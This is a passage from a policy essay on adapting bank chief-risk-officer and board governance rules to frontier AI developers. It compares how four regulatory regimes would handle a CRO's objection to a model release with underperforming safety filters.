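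AI has no comparable profession. In 2023 Schuett described AI auditing as a specialism in its infancy. Work by Gomez and colleagues suggests that the shortage of qualified people is less severe for some tasks. Ordinary security auditors can check who has access to an unreleased model, and governance auditors can check whether warnings reach the board. Only tests of the model itself need people who could otherwise be building models.

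Copying the Fed's requirement for experience at a large firm in the same industry would be a mistake, because very few companies train frontier models and most people who qualified would have worked for the developer or a close rival. A developer might therefore do best with a CRO who has run a risk function in another industry and a deputy who understands the models.

### Owners who can replace the board

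Shares in most large American banks are spread among many owners, so no single owner can remove directors for saying no to the chief executive. At Greensill Bank, a single owner chose the supervisory board, so the EU's safeguard for the head of risk gave little protection.

Several frontier developers look more like Greensill in this respect. The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX control the shareholder vote, so a rule requiring directors' consent would mainly cause delay and embarrassment there. It would be more useful at OpenAI, where the nonprofit appoints the directors, and at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of them. But the nonprofit's board or the trustees would still have to be willing to use their power.

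At a founder-controlled developer, the CRO needs to be able to report to someone the founder did not choose, most obviously a regulator. A law could require the company to tell the regulator whenever it removes its CRO, and let the departing CRO explain the reasons to the regulator in private.

### A sanction that hurts

Wells Fargo's asset cap hurt the bank more than its fines did because the cap lasted until the Fed was satisfied. An AI regulator could forbid a developer to release new models, or to train one with more computing power than its last, until the developer fixed its governance. A cap on computing power would address the danger more directly than the asset cap addressed Wells Fargo's fake accounts. But developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power, so the regulator would have to lower the cap from time to time.

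A regulator needs legal authority to impose these requirements. A bank cannot take deposits without a charter, and few customers would use a bank without deposit insurance, so governments can attach conditions to both the charter and the insurance. An American developer needs no general licence to train a model. Wills proposes prohibiting training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer accepts supervision.

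The US government can already pressure developers without such a law. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. But these model-by-model decisions don't establish what kind of CRO or committee a developer needs, and they depend on who is in office. A government that sees AI as a contest with China may also be reluctant to restrict US companies for long.

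### One release under four sets of rules

In the earlier example of the developer with unreliable filters, the company's policy requires the filters to block 95 percent of test attacks, but they block 88 percent. The CRO wants the six-week delay. The chief executive thinks the tests are too harsh and wants to release the model on Monday because a rival is about to release its own.

Without a rule, the CRO can object only to the chief executive, who can release the model anyway and dismiss the CRO the same day. California's whistleblower law might protect a CRO who told the state about a serious danger, but it would not delay the release.

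Under Regulation YY, the CRO could take the problem straight to the board's risk committee. But the committee has to meet only once a quarter, and the rule doesn't require the chief executive to wait for it. Gomez and colleagues cite 2024 figures showing that major models came out about every 110 days, so a developer could do much of its work on a model between two meetings. Even if the committee met before Monday, it could record the warning and leave the decision to management. The chief executive could still dismiss the CRO without asking the directors.

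Under the OCC's Heightened Standards, the objection would also go to the board, because the CRO should tell the directors about a disagreement with the chief executive as part of the job. If the 95 percent figure were in the board's risk appetite statement, the chief executive could not properly lower it alone. The directors would also have to approve the CRO's dismissal. But the directors could lower the figure to 85 percent on Sunday evening, and the release would then comply. The regulator might hear of the breach and demand a correction, but probably not until after Monday.

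A European-style rule would give the CRO a part in the decision and similar protection from dismissal. A company that removed its CRO would also have to tell its supervisor why, at least under the guidelines for significant banks. The company could give the CRO a veto over releases that a product committee approves, but the chief executive could take the decision to the management board, where the veto would not apply.

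| Rules | Who must hear the objection | Who must agree to dismiss the CRO | Where the objection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nobody but the chief executive | With the chief executive |
| Regulation YY | The risk committee, perhaps after the release | Nobody but the chief executive | With the committee, which need not decide |
| Heightened Standards | The chief executive and the directors | The board or its risk committee | With the directors, unless the regulator acts in time |
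| European-style rule | The directors who oversee management | The same directors | With those directors, or an owner who can replace them |

Under all four, the model can come out on Monday if the directors support the chief executive. Directors who serve shareholders would have a reason to do so, since the early release is worth about $2.5 billion to shareholders. To protect outsiders, either the directors must have a duty to put safety first, or the objection must reach a supervisor who can delay the release.

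### What to adopt first

A developer could improve on all four sets of rules without waiting for a law by adopting a standstill, under which a written objection from the CRO blocks a release until the directors have met and voted. They could do both by video within a day or two, so the burden would be small. The chief executive could no longer go ahead with a release before the board heard of the problem, and the directors could not later say that nobody had warned them.

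A developer could just as cheaply require directors' consent to dismiss the CRO, have the CRO meet privately with the board, and run a governance audit that checks whether warnings get through. No good study has shown that any of these measures works, even at banks. But they address failures that investigators documented at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank, and a developer could easily drop them if they caused trouble.

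Other bank requirements would have little effect without a supervisor to receive notice of a CRO's removal, assess the replacement, inspect the committee's records and limit the developer's growth. Personal liability for the CRO should also wait until the regulator can judge what a competent CRO would have done. Until then, the regulator would be punishing people based on hindsight.

The case for merely requiring a risk committee is weaker, because the Dodd-Frank mandate did not clearly reduce risk at the banks that had to add one. There is also little basis for prescribing the CRO's pay or directors' qualifications. Nobody can yet check whether a developer meets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so a regulator would do better to start with limits on safeguards that outsiders can test.
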